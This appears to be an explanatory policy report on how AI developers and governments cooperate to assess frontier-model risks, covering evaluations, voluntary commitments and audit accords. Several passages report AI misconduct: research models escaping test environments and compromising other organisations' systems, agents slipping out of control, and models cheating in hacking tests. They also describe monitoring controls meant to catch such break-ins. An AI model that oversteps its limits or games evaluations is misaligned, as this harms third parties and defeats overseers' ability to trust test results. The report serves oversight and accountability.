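# How AI developers and governments work together to identify AI risks, and what the public learns from it

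## What developers and governments each know about AI risks

Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have been working with governments, mainly those of the United States and Britain, to find out what harm these models could do. The best-known companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many frontier models now work as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies and governments study a fairly short list of dangers together: computer attacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and agents that do damaging things nobody asked them to do, a worry that grew sharply in 2026.

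AI developers and governments have reason to work together because judging how dangerous a model is requires knowledge from both. Developers know their own models, while governments know about weapons, enemies and attacks. Much of the knowledge on both sides is secret.

### Who holds what

A developer has access to its model before anyone outside the company does, and it knows what data the model was trained on. It can switch off the model's safeguards, such as refusal training or input and output filters, which stop the model from giving dangerous help. Once the model is on sale, the developer has logs of what customers ask it to do. It also has the results of its own tests, including those that reflect badly on it.

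Outsiders see little of this. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), the computer scientist Thorsten Holz cited recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that some of their research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gave the companies credit for reporting the incidents, but pointed out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

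Governments know things about weapons, such as which steps in making a nerve agent or a bomb are hard and which published recipes would fail. Developers' staff mostly can't see this information, which makes it hard for them to test whether their models help with such work. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how US agencies address this problem. National laboratories work on tests that use classified data to judge models' chemical and biological risks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

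Governments also have intelligence about attackers, such as which foreign spy agencies are trying to steal a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. A government can prosecute a hacker, coordinate an emergency response across hospitals and power grids, or pass a law requiring companies to answer its questions.

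This knowledge is scattered across many government offices. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, when the US set up a taskforce to test models for national security risks, it drew on the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and code-breaking. By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies.

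What developers and governments know overlaps in places. Companies see attackers at work on their own services, and CSET noted that Microsoft and OpenAI already monitor such activity together. Some government intelligence, however, never reaches the companies because sharing it would expose the source. A third group, made up of outside firms and institutes, builds tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a testing company, asked the US government which national security area to start with. The government picked chemistry, and Scale built DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions.

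### CAISI and AISI

Two government bodies do most of the testing that the public hears about. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). (US agencies began using "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI that autumn.) This report calls it CAISI to avoid confusion, because it did most of its published testing under that name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as being industry's main contact in government and leading unclassified tests for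 risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, in coordination with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It also has a trade mission, which includes resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

Its British counterpart, AISI, started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI describes its aims as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping the leading developers make their systems more secure. The two bodies published their first joint tests of unreleased models in late 2024.

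Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model. CAISI works through what it calls voluntary agreements. AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under memoranda of understanding between those companies and the UK government, according to its review of 2025. The parties therefore negotiate how much access to give, and it varies. In September 2025, AISI thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Outside evaluators generally get less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often have limited access, information and time, which weakens both the tests and confidence in them. A tester that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests also has a problem of independence, which became a subject of dispute in 2026.

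### What a precise statement of risk contains

The claim that AI could help hackers is true but too vague to check. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model, since it is true of search engines too.

In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) proposed a better standard for the risk thresholds that companies set themselves. A threshold should include "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. (The same document conceded that the science was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk, and that companies should also weigh expert forecasts and odd findings.) To meet that standard, a statement of risk needs at least five parts:

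- the exact model, with its tools, its safeguards on or off, and the computing budget it had;
- the user, who may be a novice, an expert or nobody at all, if the model works alone;
- the harmful task;
- the success rate, and over how many attempts;
- the baseline that the rate is compared with.

For a weapon or an attack, the important measure is usually uplift, which is a person's chance of succeeding with the model minus the same person's chance without it. Researchers estimate it with randomized trials, much as doctors test a drug. They give the model to a random half of the participants, leave the other half with, say, ordinary internet access, and compare the two groups. Suppose 5 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 20 of 100 complete it with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. It's also a fourfold increase, which sounds much worse, though 80 of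 the 100 people with the model still failed. Readers need both rates to interpret the result, and people most often leave out the baseline, which is the success rate without the model.

Such trials are hard to run well. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run them and found methodological problems at every stage of a study. Official guidance is only now arriving. NIST released a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until February 2027.

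NIST has warned that claims about a model's abilities often don't match what the test measured, as when accuracy on maths problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning". The mismatch can be subtle, as with DualChem. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice can get from a language model, but the headline results show what the models themselves know about chemistry. Across roughly 30 models, accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best scored roughly 67%. A high score makes uplift more plausible, but it doesn't measure what a novice can do with the model that they couldn't do before.

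### From "AI could help hackers" to something one can check

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and AISI and CAISI tested its hacking skills within a week. The results, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), are enough to rewrite the vague sentence like this:

> Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in 1 of 10 attempts. It worked alone, started with initial access to the network, and could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The best closed models had completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

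For each part of that sentence, either the developer or the government is naturally placed to supply the information, but here the government testers did more of the work than usual, since they mention no help from Moonshot.

| Part | In the Kimi K3 test | Who is best placed to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and conditions | Kimi K3 with 100 million tokens; its safeguards did not stop the attacks | Developer: the model, its tools, a version without safeguards |
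| User | None; the model worked alone | Government: who attacks, and how skilled they are. Developer: logs of who asks for such help |
| Task | 32 steps across about 20 machines | Government: how real attacks unfold |
| Success rate | 1 in 10; step 17 on average | The tester, once it has the model |
| Baseline | Best US models: step 28.5 on average. GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model: step 11 | Developers: their own models with safeguards off. Government: one test for all of them |

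Cooperation mattered for the tests in the last row. AISI and CAISI ran the American models with their safeguards switched off to see the most the models could do. Ordinary customers can't switch the safeguards off, so the American developers must have arranged it. A government tester can ask several rival companies for models without safeguards and give them all the same test. A company would have trouble getting such models from its competitors.

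The sentence is precise, but its claim is narrow. UK AISI and CAISI explained that their simulated network has no active defenders, carries no penalty for setting off alarms, and contains a path designed for an attacker to find. They therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already entered. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% (exact 95% confidence interval). The token budget also matters, because AISI found in separate work that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model appears. AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking tests, so somebody has to check that a success was real.

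The test also didn't measure uplift, since no human hacker took part, with or without the model. To estimate the actual danger from this result, one would want to know how many real companies have networks as weak as the simulated one and whether anyone is already using the model for attacks like this. Security agencies have some idea of how common such weak networks are, and the developer could check its logs for attacks. For Kimi K3, those logs would soon cover only some of the model's use, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and a developer has no logs for copies that other people run on their own machines.

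### Three channels and three audiences

Developers share information about a model in three main ways. They can let outsiders test the model, write a report on what they found and how they responded, or send a notice after an event such as an accident or the discovery of a new danger.

When governments have access to test a model themselves, nobody has to take the company's word for the result, but the tests cover only what the testers thought of and had time for. A company's report can cover everything the company knows, but readers have to trust its account. Notices are quick and specific, though a company can only send one about a problem it has found.

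Incident reporting differs from ordinary information sharing in both law and practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, explained the difference in slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions among developers, researchers and governments. An incident report is a formal notification to an authority, made within a set time after the event, and it typically goes one way. The Forum also warned against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This advice is sensible, and it also benefits the companies, which would rather share information informally without legal consequences.

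There are also three audiences for information about AI risks: governments, other developers and the public. One may learn something that the others never hear. NIST, NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published guidance on agents that slip out of control, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists telling the affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate steps, all voluntary. A company could therefore notify government without informing the public and still truthfully say that it had been transparent.

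In 2026 the US government drew up a framework for testing frontier models and kept it secret. After a lawsuit forced the release of 132 pages of records, Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that "almost nobody knows what's actually in it." Under such a framework, a developer could be completely open with the agencies and the public would still learn nothing.

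Some of the secrecy has good reasons, which differ by audience. Instructions for making a weapon should be kept from the public, and training methods from rival developers. Sometimes information should also be kept from the developer being tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to protect their test questions, because a test loses its value once a model has seen the answers.

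### The case for reporting, and for help in return

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed scheme for deciding who should receive which information. Most of its ten authors came from universities and research institutes, but two were at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, and Noam Kolt did his work on the paper there. They argued that reporting serves three goals. It makes people aware of risks. It pushes companies towards better practice, since a developer that learns of a new danger in a rival's model can tighten its own safety framework, the published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks. It also gives policymakers enough information to write sensible rules, or to call in national security experts when a model shows some new skill with viruses.

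They then sorted the information by recipient. Details of how a company builds and deploys a model would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and countermeasures would also go to other developers and independent experts. In computer security, for example, only officials would see the list of training datasets, the hardware and the locations of the data centres. Officials, other developers and independent experts would all see the results of attack tests, full reports of any theft of model weights, and evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws. Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, to prevent free-riding.

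Kolt and colleagues admitted that the line is blurry. In their biology list, an evaluation of a model's skills in biological science goes only to government, while the results of tests for dangerous biological skills go to all three groups. It's hard to see how anyone could write up the second without revealing much of the first. The recipients include experts from universities and civil society who can keep the material secure, but not the public.

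The paper acknowledges that companies have reasons to withhold information. A report may reveal trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or give evidence to someone suing it. The most serious objection is that a duty to disclose test results could lead companies to test less, which would leave everyone knowing less than before. The paper's proposals include legal protection for companies that report, anonymous reports to rivals and experts, and a deposit refunded gradually to developers that take part in good faith. There are so few frontier developers, though, that readers could often guess which one a report came from. Companies can also submit inaccurate or incomplete reports. The main remedy proposed is legal penalties, which exist only where a legislature has passed them. The authors also doubted whether government agencies were ready to understand the reports and keep them safe.

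In that scheme, nearly all the information goes from companies to government. CSET argued that government should also help companies, which have promised to manage severe risks but can't do some of the work themselves. Defending model weights against a foreign intelligence service could take years, and US agencies have long experience of running secure facilities. They could share that experience even where they can't share the intelligence behind it. CSET also wanted CAISI to advise on how much risk is too much, because a company that sets its own limit will feel pressure to ignore it once a competitor releases something just as dangerous.

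CSET also proposed telling the public much more than Kolt and colleagues had. It wanted every frontier company to publish the document that defines how its models should behave, enough evidence for outside experts to judge whether the company is following its own safety framework, and who has access to the most powerful capabilities. It was torn about disclosing new capabilities and incidents. Officials may want some temporary ambiguity so they have time to respond, but too much secrecy creates mistrust abroad and leaves civil society unable to act.

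Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, went further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He called for safety tests that are public and that people can interpret, arguing that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. But public tests become less reliable over time. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why Scale keeps DualChem's questions private. The Kimi K3 assessment was partly public. One of its two main tests is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, which others can run. For the simulated network, AISI and CAISI published the number of steps, the budget, the scores and the known weaknesses.

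## Promises signed at the White House in 2023 and 2026

The White House has twice asked AI developers to sign a list of promises, under President Biden in 2023 and under President Trump in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both lists. Neither list is law. Under the British standard for risk thresholds, several observers with the same information should reach the same verdict. That standard works just as well for promises. If nobody could tell that a company had broken a promise, the promise gives the public little reason to expect anything in particular from the company.

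### The eight promises of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The three promises in italics below deal with outside testing, sharing information with government, and reporting to the public. The companies promised:

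1. *to red-team their models (attack them in order to find their weaknesses), using outsiders as well as their own staff;*
2. *to share information with governments and other companies about safety problems, dangerous new abilities and attempts to get around safeguards;*
3. to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own employees;
4. to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws;
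5. to develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI made a sound or picture;
6. *to publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and on how they tested them for safety;*
7. to study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and to empower the staff who work on safety;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help students, workers and citizens adapt to the technology.

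The red-teaming promise covered many risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, AI control of other systems, and harm to society.

The July signatories limited their promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. Read literally, this wording would have let a company behind the leaders release a model almost as good as the best one without having promised anything about it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model stronger than the signing company's own best. This still left out a company's smaller and cheaper models.

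The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises stayed in place.

### What the companies could show

The White House created no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), four outside researchers scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024.

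The researchers first turned excerpts from the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, two to seven for each promise. For the promise to share information, they asked whether the company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with government, whether it belongs to a forum for sharing, and whether that forum passes on information about risks.

For each company and question, the researchers searched the company's own publications by hand, then used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and other people's analysis. A company got one point if its documents showed it had done what the question asked, and none otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every case separately, giving a source and a quotation for each decision, and all four settled the disagreements.

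The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

The companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. They scored highest on watermarks and similar methods, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that produce sound or pictures and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

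The scores for testing, sharing and reporting varied widely from one part of a promise to another:

| What the company promised | Companies that showed they did it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Publish what its models can do | 16 |
| Publish which uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that passes on information about risks | 7 |
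| Red-team its models for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |

The companies were best at keeping promises that also helped them sell something. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the market rewards a company much more for publishing its models' capabilities than for telling officials about their dangers.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies in both rows at the bottom of the table. They got credit for sharing information with government because they had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models directly. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to give the government nonpublic information.

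### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only the promise on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, so a company could have guarded its weights well and briefed officials every month and still scored zero on both promises. It might also have lacked permission to disclose what it had told a government.

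The problem is worst for model weights, because a full description of the defences would help a thief. The 17% therefore measures how much the companies disclosed about their security. Their actual security could be much better or just as bad, and nobody outside can check. Still, at least one company had published something to satisfy each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

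The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

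In 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Their answers showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and public reporting. This is consistent with the scores and makes it less likely that the scores are low only because companies keep good work secret, though the answers were brief and self-reported.

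It is harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months probably don't explain a gap that large. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the promises better. If they were right, part of OpenAI's high score reflects things it would have done anyway. Measuring the promises' effect would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed, and the White House didn't ask for that information.

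### The accord of September 2026

The second set of promises came after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

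On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House. More than 30 people sat at the table, but only six company leaders signed the resulting document with him: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Of their companies, only xAI had not signed the 2023 promises. Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026, as AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) noted.

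Trump posted the document on his social media site that evening. It goes by two names, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and is less than 400 words long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms almost in full. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to set up four layers of checks:

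1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The areas to watch include hacking and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. A team inside the company makes sure that these controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
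3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It oversees their work and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company is testing a model's hacking skills and the model finds a way onto the internet. The controls should block it or at least raise an alarm. The internal team, and then the outside auditor, should already have checked that the alarm works. If the alarm fails anyway, the board committee should hear about it and make sure someone fixes it. A company could follow all of these steps without telling anyone outside the company except its auditor.

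The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and share good practice. They added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they were committed to the steps either way.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called it a "statement of principles" and said the commitments were voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Among the executives, Amodei called the accord "a start", and Musk said the companies had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework.

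Trump also said that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He didn't say who might sit on the committee or what powers it would have.

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). The task force might take on the committee's job. But the accord gives no government body the right to see a company's audit, so Clayton would have to get that right elsewhere or rely on the companies to cooperate.

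Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already had some of the four layers in some form or had promised them. The board committee and the separate internal team go further than anything in the 2023 list. But the accord leaves out several of the earlier promises, including those to share information with government, report to the public, protect model weights and pay outsiders to find flaws.

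### Is each promise specific enough to be broken?

Many of the 2023 promises were too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken them. The companies committed themselves to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", for example, without saying how much privacy or which dangers to children. In a study by Wang and colleagues, two people scored the companies using the same documents and questions, and they agreed on 76% of their first judgements. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the promises, which suggests that a company and its critics would have even more trouble agreeing.

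The 2026 accord is better in one respect. Anyone who knew the facts could tell whether a company had kept its promises to hire an external auditor and set up a board committee, although the accord sets no deadline for either.

The signatories promised "robust" controls that work "as intended", but each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. If a company designed its monitoring to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other systems, an auditor who found that it caught half would have to report that it works as intended. The accord contains no standard for judging whether half is good enough. The companies plan to write such standards together at their meetings.

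The outside testing promised in 2023 was different because red-teamers attack the model itself. They may find a danger that the company never thought of and so built no control for, which an audit of the controls could miss.

The promise about hacking comes closest to a result that outsiders could judge. If a company's model breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, the controls have failed to do what the company said they would. The company could still reply that it promised only good controls, which sometimes fail. A clearer promise would specify an acceptable failure rate in specific tests and what the company must do if it exceeds that rate.

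### Who checks, and who sees the result?

In 2023, companies could report on themselves and academics could read those reports, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether a company had kept its promises. The 2026 accord gives that job to auditors, which is an improvement if they are independent and get enough access.

The accord doesn't explain how to ensure either. The company "partners" with an auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays it. There is no official list of qualified auditors and no minimum level of access to the models. An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, since the company can look for another auditor if it dislikes this one.

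Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other", which would be a further check. They have the expertise to do this, and a company might want to point out a competitor's failure, but the accord doesn't give companies access to each other's audits. The companies also share an interest in keeping their common standards easy to meet.

A government committee could help if people trusted it to be independent of the companies, but that trust might be hard to earn. The Straits Times reported that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a reason to put the government committee's powers and members in writing, though it doesn't show that Trump would protect OpenAI from an unfavorable audit.

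The two sets of promises differ most in who gets to see the results. The 2023 signatories promised to report to the public and to share certain information with governments and each other, though many had little evidence of following through. Under the 2026 accord, which the president also signed, the auditors report to the board committee. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they didn't promise to publish an auditor's report, or even a summary, or to send one to the government.

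Like the accord, financial auditing of listed companies involves internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. But a financial auditor judges the accounts against standards that the company didn't write, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord omits these two features, which let outsiders rely on the audit.

### What follows a breach?

Neither set of promises contains a penalty. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP about the 2026 accord, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He thought the audit was the strongest measure in the accord, but said it wouldn't stop incidents like those that led to the accord.

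Signed promises may still have some legal force. US consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers about their own practices, so a company that claimed to have had an independent audit when it hadn't could be breaking the law. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a company that promised "robust" controls didn't have them.

The remaining incentive is reputation, which Trump relied on when he said that the companies themselves would be at stake if something went wrong. It can be a strong incentive, particularly for companies that sell to banks, hospitals and governments. But customers can punish a company only for failures they hear about, and the accord gives them no right to be told. They might still learn of a break-in at another organisation, because the victim may notice it, but they probably wouldn't learn of a weak control that hasn't yet caused harm.

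### The defence of voluntary promises

The first argument for voluntary promises is that they are quick to make. A president and six executives can sign a page in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years to pass a law, and the models keep changing in the meantime. The White House stressed in its 2023 announcement that the companies would act immediately, and the 2026 signatories also acted without waiting for Congress.

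Voluntary promises also have the advantage of flexibility. Wang and colleagues, who sharply criticised the 2023 promises, accepted that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal. A company can concentrate on reducing a danger instead of its legal exposure, and can follow one set of practices in several countries with different laws. This flexibility matters because nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model. Similarly, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

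Promises can also prepare the way for a law. Companies that have already hired auditors know what audits cost, and legislators can copy what works. A company that has agreed to outside audits will also find it awkward to tell Congress that they are impossible. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that internal controls and outside auditors already appear in draft state and federal rules. Barbry thought that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially when calls for regulation are growing.

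The record since 2023 weakens this last argument. The companies that signed under Biden expected regulations to replace their promises. Three years later, Trump and many of the same companies signed a second voluntary document, which again left legislation for later. Earlier that day, Trump had promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

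Critics worry that promises can replace a law instead of preparing for one. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race among developers would reduce the harms. On 21 September, eight days before the accord, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign their declaration.

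Wang and colleagues found little evidence so far on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better, because most of them are so new. They recommended that each promise in the next voluntary agreement suit the kind of company making it and state both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also recommended that companies publish an account of what they have done, for instance six months after signing.

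The White House could have followed this advice in 2026, without passing a law or slowing anything down, by adding one sentence to the accord that required each company to name its auditor and publish a summary of the findings by March 2027. Neither speed nor flexibility required the results to stay inside the company, which is the best reason to doubt that they explain the accord's weaknesses.

### The Paris Call

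Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which the White House accord does not require. They also promised outside testing, but only "where appropriate", so a company could decide that testing isn't appropriate. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it would be about as hard to catch a company breaking these promises as the American ones. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google and Meta, which promised external audits in Washington but have not promised to share incident alerts. Microsoft has not promised external audits.

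## Government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2024 and 2025

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let CAISI test their models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda give CAISI access to major new models before and after public release. CAISI and the companies also planned to study how to measure and reduce risks, and CAISI planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements. CAISI signed agreements with other developers in May 2026.

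Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda aren't legally binding. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the full texts weren't public, and that the announcement set no penalty for ignoring a test result and didn't define which results would require action. The companies also had no duty to tell the public about safety problems. AISI had a similar arrangement from 2023. Haven reported that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given it models before release, but that outsiders didn't know whether OpenAI had.

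### The joint tests of late 2024

CAISI and AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each company their findings before the release and published them afterwards, on 19 November and 18 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other with methods and interpretation. Anthropic disclosed the testing at release in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, four weeks before the institutes published their results.

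The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also attacked Claude's safeguards. They gave the same tests to models already on sale, because a new model adds less danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and compared o1 with all four.

In the hacking tests, each model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task, ran the commands it proposed on an isolated virtual computer, sent back the results and repeated the cycle. The model succeeded if it found a hidden string of text. When CAISI tested o1, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. CAISI counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked, since a real hacker can usually see that an attack has failed and try again. o1 solved 45%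 of the challenges by this measure, while its average success rate on a single attempt was about 35%.

These are the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
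| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

An "apprentice" here is someone with one to three years of professional experience in computer security.

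Neither model was far ahead of models already on the market. The main exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had. But none of the five models in that test solved any challenge that had taken the first successful human team more than 75 minutes.

Most of the smaller gaps in the table mean very little. The upgraded Claude was the subject of the November round and a comparison model in the December one. Between the two, its score rose from 36% to 46% on AISI's apprentice-level tasks and fell from 57% to at most 49% on CAISI's machine-learning tasks. AISI had 13 apprentice-level tasks, so ten percentage points is little more than one task. These numbers are too noisy to rank the models by, and the testers warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

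In biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of them. With ordinary bioinformatics software, however, Claude beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 came close. Testing without the software would have underestimated what a competent user could do with either model. CAISI didn't measure uplift. In the full report on o1, published under the institutes' earlier names (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), CAISI said it remained uncertain how these skills would translate into real-world risks, and it recommended laboratory trials of uplift to find out. AISI chose not to publish its own biology results for either model.

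The test of o1 also drew on expertise from several US government agencies. Experts from the NSA and CISA read records of the hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. A company could hire former officials for this work but would have trouble getting help from serving ones.

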